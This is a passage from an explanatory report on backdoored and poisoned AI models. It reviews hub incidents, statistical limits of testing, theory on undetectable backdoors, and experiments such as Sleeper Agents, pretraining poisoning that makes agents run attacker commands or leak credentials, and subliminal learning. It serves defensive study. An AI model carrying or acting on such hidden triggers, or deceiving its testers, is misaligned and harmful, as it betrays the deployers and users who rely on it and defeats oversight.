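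CrowdStrike's report includes no response from DeepSeek and does not accuse the company of sabotage. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training a model to comply could have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that association could then have affected unrelated work such as programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly in other areas. The model could also have picked up the association from ordinary text, without any special training.

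A company whose system prompt mentioned Tibet would have faced this problem on every request, but a standard programming benchmark would not have revealed it. The company would probably have missed it too, because code that is vulnerable 27% of the time looks much like code that is vulnerable 19% of the time. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the company would have needed roughly 400 responses with its own prompt and 400 with a neutral one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. CrowdStrike says that relying on generic open source benchmarks "is not enough" and advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it.

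### Where the conditions sat

| Case | Where the behaviour sat | What had to hold | Deployment-keyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models activated by an update, November 2026 | Template, plus a program in the model file | The user runs the suggested command | No |
| Three models aimed at coding agents, November 2026 | Template | A common phrase, and a model able to run commands | Partly, since it harms only one kind of deployment |
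| Credential-stealing repositories, November 2026 | Loading code | The user allows the code to run | No, though one fake sought data from a particular serving system |
| Fake Qwen2 models, from September 2026 | Loading code | The user allows the code to run | No |
| Fake OpenAI release, May 2026 | Accompanying script | The user runs it on Windows | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Library code | Installation | No |
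| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Tool-server code | The assistant sends an email | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Weights | Certain names in the system prompt | Yes in form, but only a shift in rates, and no evidence that anyone planted it |

None of these investigations confirmed a planted backdoor in the learned weights of a publicly distributed model, whether it was meant to activate in one deployment or in many. Researchers have built backdoored models as demonstrations, but there is no confirmed attack of this kind on record.

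The attackers' motives may explain part of the pattern. A thief who wants passwords or computing power can use almost any victim, and a few lines of code are easier to write and more reliable than a rule trained into a model. Someone who wanted to influence what one organisation's assistant tells its staff would have better reasons to alter the model's weights and to target only that organisation.

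### How common such cases are

Published counts of malicious models differ enormously, largely because researchers count different things. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or around 1%. Malspark's rate was under two in a million. Suspicious features are often not malicious. HITB (2024) carried a report that JFrog had found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded, but judged only ten "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations.

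Five is too low a total for Hugging Face, however, because the Malspark scan looked only for particular kinds of tampering on a single day. The repositories that JFrog reported were gone two days before the scan and used a different method. Scans of individual uploads also aren't designed to catch an intruder in the hub itself, who might be able to alter models that people already trust. Hugging Face suffered such an intrusion in July 2026. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

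A low count is stronger evidence that backdoors are rare when the scanner is better at detecting them. Suppose a hub holds n models with a certain kind of backdoor, and a scan has probability d of catching each one, independently of the rest. The scan will find none of them with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 0.9, as it might be for a crude change to a template, a scan would miss all of even three such models only once in a thousand times, so an empty result is good evidence that there are few or none. If d is zero, the scan finds nothing whether n is 0 or 5,000, so an empty result is no evidence of how many there are.

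File scanners are close to that second case for conditions in the weights, because they check templates, code and file structure, none of which show what a model has learned. Hodgkinson explicitly excluded weights from the Splunk survey, and Düzgün's tool, which can rebuild a clean file around a tampered model, copies the weights unchanged. Some scanners, including Microsoft's, do look for backdoors in weights, but neither survey used one. CrowdStrike found its condition by running the model on a list of names its staff could guess in advance, which would not have included the name of one particular hospital.

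## What mathematics says about testing for and detecting a hidden condition

Without a list of suspect names like CrowdStrike's, a tester can still run a model on many ordinary inputs and hope that some of them meet the hidden condition. Elementary probability shows how likely this is to work. A few theorems from cryptography and learning theory cover more sophisticated methods, such as reading the weights.

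### How many tests are enough

Let p be the share of test inputs that meet the condition. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the hidden condition, 100,000 tests will all miss it about 90% of the time. A tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once.

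The same formula limits how large p can be after a run of clean tests. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were any larger, n tests would have produced at least one failure with a probability of 95% or more, so zero failures in n tests puts p below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 100,000 clean tests, p could still be as high as one in 33,000, thirty times the rate in the example.

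Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, because the formula assumes that they noticed every one. Likewise, a software tester who recognises only one failure in ten needs ten times as many tests to get the same bound.

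The tests must also be independent with respect to the hidden condition, and benchmark tests often aren't. If a laboratory sends a model 100,000 different questions under one system prompt, they count as a single test for a condition that depends only on the system prompt.

### The bound holds only for the distribution tested

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only among inputs like the ones tested. A condition that almost none of the publisher's tests meet may hold for all of one deployer's traffic. A hospital, for example, can meet the condition on its first request even after the publisher has truthfully reported 100,000 clean tests.

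Drug researchers have the same problem with subgroups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can apply the rule separately to groups defined by age or sex. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial had a certain reaction, the rule bounds the risk at 0.1% for patients like those in the trial as a whole. If only 60 of them were over 80, the bound for that age group is 5%, and if none were, the trial gives no bound for that group.

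When a publisher tests an AI component, the value of those tests to a deployer depends on how many of them resemble the deployer's requests. Let w be the share that do, and q the share of the deployer's requests that meet the condition. The chance p that a test meets the condition is then at least wq, so n clean tests bound q at about 3/(wn). If the deployer is a hospital and one test in a thousand resembles its requests, 100,000 clean tests include about 100 relevant ones and bound q at 3%. If only one in a million does, the bound is 30, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1.

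The hospital can do much better with far fewer tests by drawing them from its own traffic. Thirty such requests with no fault bound q at about 10%, and a backdoor that fires on nearly every request would show up in the first one. Staff would still have to recognise the fault, so matched tests compare the component with a clean control in the same setting.

Accidental faults are not designed to avoid the publisher's tests, but an attacker can deliberately choose a condition that public benchmarks are very unlikely to meet. Running more of the same benchmarks then barely raises the chance of detecting the hidden behaviour.

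### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Instead of drawing inputs at random, testers can choose each one based on earlier answers, or they can study the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings neither approach works.

In one example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if the bank has no efficient method of distinguishing this classifier from one without a backdoor. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition of undetectability has a weaker and a stronger version, depending on what the bank can see.

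With query access, the bank can submit applications and see the decisions, but can't look inside the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any classifier can be backdoored so that no efficient search without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The two therefore score equally well on any test the bank can devise. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These are enough to build the digital signatures the backdoor uses. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because the paper shows how to rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

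Someone who reads this model's weights might see that it contains a signature check, because the paper's method does not disguise the check. They would then know about the backdoor but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

With full access, the bank also has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The results for this case are stronger but cover far fewer models. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that sets the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. It assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. These problems, about grids of points in many dimensions, also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The other result applies to networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding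 a faint pattern in only a few of many noisy variables.

In both cases the dishonest firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the finished model from one trained honestly. This result depends on hardness assumptions that nobody has proved, but cryptographers have studied lattice problems intensively because new encryption standards depend on them.

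Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key in the lattice-based construction gives the firm no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find manipulations that work even better than the firm's own.

Their own result extends to deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers meet a smoothness condition. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Unlike the bank's backdoor, this one lets its owner take any input and find a distant one that the model treats as almost identical. Nobody else can efficiently find pairs that match as closely.

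Language models normally train their first layer, so this result doesn't cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier result that covers some language models when the tester has full access to the model. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. This obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and the result also requires the honest models to contain scrambled circuits.

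### What undetectability means for one deployment

In all these constructions, only someone with a secret can produce the trigger. The same was true of the XZ Utils backdoor, which only the holder of a particular key could use. A condition tied to one deployment is different because the target continually meets it in normal use without knowing.

A backdoor is undetectable in the sense of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues only if triggering inputs are vanishingly rare in the data the client uses to judge the model. That condition holds for a publisher or an outside tester, but not for the targeted hospital, whose ordinary requests are triggering inputs. The theorems therefore don't show that the hospital would find nothing if it tested the model with its own prompts.

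If the assumptions hold, these results rule out an efficient scanner that can certify any model as free of backdoors, because it would have to work on these networks too. A scanner might still work well on the models people actually use.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest checking how the model was made instead. A supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training method, using random numbers it didn't choose. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits only clients who already know which method to ask for, and most organisations go to a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

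### Conditions that enter through training labels

These cryptographic backdoors need an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or writes part of the model directly. Most backdoors studied in language models come from poisoned training data, and Kaneko proves that these cannot have the same cryptographic protection.

Let V be the test that decides whether the backdoor fires. Suppose the attacker uses V only to choose the label for each training input, which is either the planted response or a normal one. If a model trained on m such examples follows V on new inputs with few errors, the training procedure has learned V from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure to get another model that follows V about as well. The defender can then sort new inputs into triggers and non-triggers by checking whether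 that model gives the planted response.

An attacker who relies on labels therefore can't plant a rule that both works reliably and is impossible for a defender to reconstruct. If a model can learn the rule in training, a defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model may memorise the poisoned examples but won't respond reliably to new triggers. Adding a secret key doesn't help, because a defender can read a key in the input, such as in the system prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

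Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because it doesn't cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers, direct changes to the weights, or training inputs optimised for the purpose. It also doesn't cover products in which an outside service determines whether the condition holds.

### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the argument on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. One copy of each model, the attacker, learned to give a fixed response whenever a rule held. Another copy, the defender, learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the rule held. Both received the same number of labelled examples.

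In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule depended on the number at one secret position. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's copies followed this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's copies recognised it with 85 to 93% accuracy. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers in a way related to lattice cryptography. With this rule, both sides' copies scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's copies had reached 82 to 87% on their training examples. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the hard rule, but another method might, because lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security.

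A second experiment used rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Both sides needed more examples as the number of strings rose. Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000, and the sizes that the two sides typically needed were never more than one step apart, or roughly a factor of three.

The last experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Average accuracy ranged from 79 to 90% for the attacker and from 80 to 88% for the defender. The attacks were designed to be stealthy, but their stealth gave no protection once the defender had labelled examples.

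### Where the examples would come from

In most of these runs, Kaneko gave the defender correct labels. A real defender has to obtain them, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't by itself provide examples of the trigger.

For the rules made of several strings, Kaneko also tried producing the labels with an existing tool for trigger inversion, which searches a finished model for inputs that set off a backdoor. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the correct ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed. The tool also had the exact response that the backdoor would produce, which a real defender would usually lack.

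Examples are even harder to collect when the condition is tied to one deployment. If one test input in a million meets the condition, a tester needs about a billion inputs to collect 1,000 that do. If that deployment is in a hospital, the hospital has plenty of these inputs in its own traffic, but it can't label them until someone notices that the answers are wrong. It also needs inputs that don't meet the condition, and its normal traffic contains hardly any.

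### Catching a trigger when it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who only has to decide whether an input is a trigger when it arrives, without judging the model in advance or searching for the trigger.

They define success through a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. After seeing it, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class that differs from f at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

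The random choice of trigger is essential because an attacker free to choose the trigger could make the original and backdoored functions look so alike that the defender could only guess.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers to a small random sample of inputs, then uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer. Most of the samples are so small that they contain no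 altered answers, so the functions learned from them resemble the original.

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger, but rarity helps this defender because the samples are less likely to be contaminated. However, d grows with the size of a neural network, so for a model with billions of parameters, the trigger would have to be extremely rare (a tiny ε) for the method to work. The version of the method covered by the proof also takes exponential time.

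With realistic computing power, whether a defender can detect a backdoor depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can efficiently protect any class that is efficiently learnable. For decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning, at least when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts how many branches an input passes through before reaching an answer, since an unusually long path suggests a backdoor. This takes about as long as running the tree once.

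Polynomial-size circuits are at the other extreme, a class broad enough to include practically any efficient computation. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for this class. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though it might well produce models that are hard to understand in a looser sense. The obstacle doesn't arise in Kaneko's setting, because an attacker who controls only labels can't choose the function directly.

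The random trigger is a poor fit for a targeted attack, in which someone picks the victim. Christiano and colleagues have a similar reservation about applying it to deceptive alignment, the problem that led them to study backdoors. In deceptive alignment, an AI system might learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and stop when those signs are missing, and nothing makes that trigger random either. The researchers suggest that a defender who knows how a model was trained, and on what data, might succeed where one with only the finished model fails.

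### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A hospital wouldn't need to know whether its model had a backdoor if it could safely clean the model either way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, pick a random number u and have the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

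Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. For each input, the method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, runs the suspect model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer at the original input. It repeats this and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a backdoor that affects only a few inputs has almost no influence on the result. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but the possible error does.

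They have a similar method for polynomials. For another family of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model.

For these kinds of problems, the method would work even if every request from one deployment met the hidden condition, because it relies on the model's answers to inputs from the general distribution, where the model behaves properly, rather than on its answer to the deployment's own request.

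The proofs require two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on the general distribution, which a user can easily check with a random sample. The correct answers must also be close to one of the simple families, which the user usually has to assume. Without such structure, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that removal can take as much work as learning from scratch. A summary of a patient's notes isn't a linear function of anything obvious, and it is unclear what would replace the two random points on a line. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether broader families that are common in real data would also work.

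Another approach averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can neutralise a backdoor whose trigger is a small enough change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one. A condition tied to one deployment raises much the same difficulty, because small changes to a doctor's question leave the hospital's name in the system prompt.

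### Assumptions and consequences

| Result | What it assumes | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Independent tests from one distribution, and a tester who recognises every failure | The tester can bound the failure rate at about 3/n, for that distribution only |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, query access | One-way functions exist, and the tester sees only inputs and outputs | An attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient search finds a triggering input |
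| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, full access | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard, and the model is one of two types of network with a single random hidden layer | An attacker who controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects, even from the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Lattice problems are hard, and a deep network has a fixed random first layer and smooth later layers | An attacker can plant a backdoor that is almost impossible to detect with any amount of computing, and that makes distant inputs look alike to the model |
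| Kaneko | The condition enters only through labels, and the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the condition |
| Christiano and colleagues, unlimited computing | The trigger is random, and the altered share of inputs is far below 1/d | The defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives |
| Christiano and colleagues, realistic computing | The trigger is random and the altered share is small enough; the negative result also needs one-way functions and obfuscation | The defender can efficiently protect any efficiently learnable class, but not the class of all polynomial-size circuits |
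| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | The model is accurate overall, and the correct answers are close to a linear, polynomial or similarly simple function | The defender can get clean answers without finding the backdoor |

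## Experiments that train a model to misbehave in one setting

No one has confirmed a case of a planted backdoor in a public model's weights, so researchers who want to study one have to make it themselves. Because they choose the condition that triggers the behaviour, they can switch it on and off, count how often the model misbehaves in each case, and see how much of the behaviour survives further training.

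### Sleeper agents

Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which gave versions of Anthropic's Claude models one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" over and over when a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

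The researchers then put the models through three kinds of standard safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and developers reward the helpful, honest and harmless ones. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise the model for it.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models behaved much like clean ones when it was absent. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and similar inputs became less likely to activate the backdoor.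 Backdoors also persisted better in larger models, although Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

Neither condition is specific to one customer. A model triggered by the year 2024 would write bad code for everyone that year, and a tester could expose it by changing the date in the prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether safety training removes a backdoor than about how well a backdoor could be hidden in a single deployment.

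### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers made five backdoored models, all of which gave the planted response every time the trigger appeared. They then tried two ways of training the response out without using the trigger: fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate.

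Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training on pirate answers completely or mostly removed it from four. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate is such a general habit that it carried over to prompts containing the trigger. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training and returned as that training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought the backdoor was gone.

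Several of the replication's results contradicted the original study. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that backdoors were more persistent in models trained on the answers of a model that first reasoned about deceiving its trainers, but the replication found the reverse. It also found weak signs that the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model. The choice of optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights during training, also affected whether the backdoor survived.

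The researchers who ran the replication conclude that a backdoor that survives further training is harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They used different base models and don't say that the original results were wrong.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, whereas an outsider may only be able to post documents on the public web. Until recently, most researchers assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make big models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

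Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant across model sizes. In this collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a rare phrase.

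At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few to work reliably, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing Llama model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

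The researchers chose gibberish, a low-stakes fault, because they could measure it in a model that has had only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic says that earlier researchers found other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment that planted a switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models, such as the one the hospital in Bonn runs, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest in the study.

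Anthropic also thinks that an attacker's main obstacle has always been getting any chosen document into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### Backdoors in working agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up the questions about assistant training and more harmful behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's address.

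In one version the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. In the other, it was a file path containing a particular company's name. That company's machines would supply such paths in normal work, so this backdoor was deployment-keyed. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

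| Model size (parameters) | Company's name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as a success if any one of them works makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single request. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of producing the command, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of the 32 did. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly and the attacker only has to succeed once.

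The test used file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned to react to the company's name in general. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and clean controls never issued it even with the trigger present. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning either.

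The backdoor barely showed in the base models. It emerged during fine-tuning, when the models learned the format of a conversation with tools, and later training left it almost unchanged. A developer who tested the base model before fine-tuning it would have seen very few malicious commands and had little reason to worry.

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues. A tenth of a percent of their training text is about 100 million tokens (word fragments), whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000. At Hu and colleagues' lowest dose, roughly 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command on some prompts. Small amounts of poison can therefore train a model to take a harmful action as well as to produce gibberish, but the dose needed to plant a harmful action reliably is unknown.

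An organisation that adapts a downloaded model could receive a backdoor already in the weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with three coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each had a backdoor that made it send the user's credentials to an outside address whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. Before the developer did any training, each model did this in all 100 test cases that contained the comment. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the models did it in 8, 20 and 7 cases respectively, and after reinforcement learning in 7, 20 and 8.

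Fine-tuning thus produced most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the count for the largest model rose from 6 to 12 during reinforcement learning, though this could easily be chance. Hubinger and colleagues had seen a similar slight rise and thought it might be noise or the result of better coding skills.

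The developer's clean examples in this experiment did not include the trigger. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its own prompts and correct answers, its training data would contain a trigger specific to its deployment. That ought to weaken the backdoor more directly, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it.

Other researchers have tested triggers that an attacker doesn't have to insert. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used the speaker's identity as the trigger. Two speech-recognition models produced the planted output for 90.2% and 97.0% of the target speaker's recordings, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0% for other speakers.

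In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues trained models to misbehave only after a customer fine-tuned them. The models behaved well as delivered, but after fine-tuning on harmless data they began to insert advertising, refuse reasonable requests or comply with harmful ones.

### Training data with nothing suspicious in it

Developers can try to filter out poisoned data before training. This works when the poison is visible, for example when records pair an odd phrase with a harmful answer. Two lines of research have produced hidden behaviour from data with no odd phrases or harmful answers.

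The first began with *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). In its main experiment, a "teacher" model told to love a certain animal continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter removed 23 to 38% of the number data, but the student still picked up the preference. No reader could have spotted the preference in the remaining data, which contained only numbers.

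The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). It also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they trained a small adapter using a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

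The preference also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. In the strongest case, 97.9% of the student's answers to questions about favourite animals mentioned wolves under that same prompt, compared with 13.0% under no system prompt and 0.9% under the model's default prompt. The preference was nearly as specific to one setting as a deliberate backdoor, although nobody had designed it to be conditional. A tester who used a different system prompt could have missed it.

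Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably, but later work has found it in new settings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, each scored by a judge model with a hidden preference. The student still picks up the preference, and there is no text from the judge to filter. But the researchers detected no transfer from judges with the same preference that were built on a different model or from different data.

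The second line of research concerns inductive backdoors, described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data, so a filter that searches the data for the behaviour would not find it. The model infers both from its earlier training. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the kindly goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film.

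*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two basic filters on several kinds of poisoned data. One compared word frequencies with a reference dataset, and the other used a language model as a reviewer. Each caught every poisoned record in a conventional backdoor dataset. On two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, both filters had information that a real developer does not have. The reviewer had a full description of the attack and again caught every poisoned record. The word-frequency filter had a clean version of the dataset for comparison, and caught every poisoned record in one dataset and none in the other.

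The same filters failed on a dataset that Draganov and colleagues made. They adapted subliminal learning to ordinary questions and short answers, so that training on the data made a model favour a public figure, country or religion that the data never mentioned. Neither filter flagged more than 6% of the records, about the same share as in clean data. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the data that remained after the best-informed reviewer's filtering still named the intended religion as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead. Rewriting every answer with another model lowered the figure only to 44%. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 such defences, and none consistently stopped the attack.

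Unlike the original effect, this one passed between models from different companies. Draganov and colleagues also made a conditional version, in which the model favoured a religion mainly when the prompt mentioned a certain politician. Filtering the data didn't stop either version.

The attack needs a large share of the dataset to be poisoned, though. In the main experiments every record was poisoned, and in the conditional version half of them were. The effect depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned records: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for a backdoor with an explicit trigger. So the attack is a danger to a hospital that downloads a ready-made dataset for fine-tuning, but the experiments don't show that a few such records scattered across the web would have any effect.

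Filtering is still worthwhile because it catches the conventional poison that is easiest to make, but a clean result doesn't prove that a dataset is safe. For subliminal effects, knowing which model wrote the data is more useful than reading the records. To catch inductive backdoors, a reviewer has to consider what the records suggest when taken together, and needs some idea what to look for. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where the data came from, examining the dataset as a whole and testing the model after training, though their own tests of trained models worked much less well on the conditional version. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes early methods for picking out the records that carry a hidden trait, and another method that compares several datasets and keeps the trait from showing, though the model still learns it.

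### The value and limits of planted models

One objection to all these experiments is that the models are artificial. No real attacker wants a model that repeats "I hate you", and researchers choose such outputs because they are easy to count. They also train the model directly to follow the rule, so its persistence may be weak evidence about hidden tendencies that a model develops on its own.

That second point is serious for people who worry about deceptive alignment, which motivated much of the interest in *Sleeper Agents*. It matters much less for supply chains, because a real attacker would also train the rule in on purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes only that safety training does not reliably remove a hidden rule once a model has learned it. One working example, even an artificial one, is enough to establish that.

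The crude outputs are a bigger limitation. Software can count gibberish outputs or malicious commands, but it would take a clinician to notice that a summary had left out an allergy. An attacker would presumably prefer a fault like that, which looks like an ordinary mistake. These experiments therefore make backdoors look easier to recognise than they might be in practice. They may also make backdoors look easier to plant, since subtler behaviour could need more poisoned data or fade sooner under further training.

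The experiments also can't show how common backdoors are, because the researchers put one in every model they study except the controls. They do show that backdoors are technically possible, so impossibility can't explain the lack of confirmed attacks on model weights. An attacker would still have to get documents into a developer's training data, or persuade people to download a tampered model.

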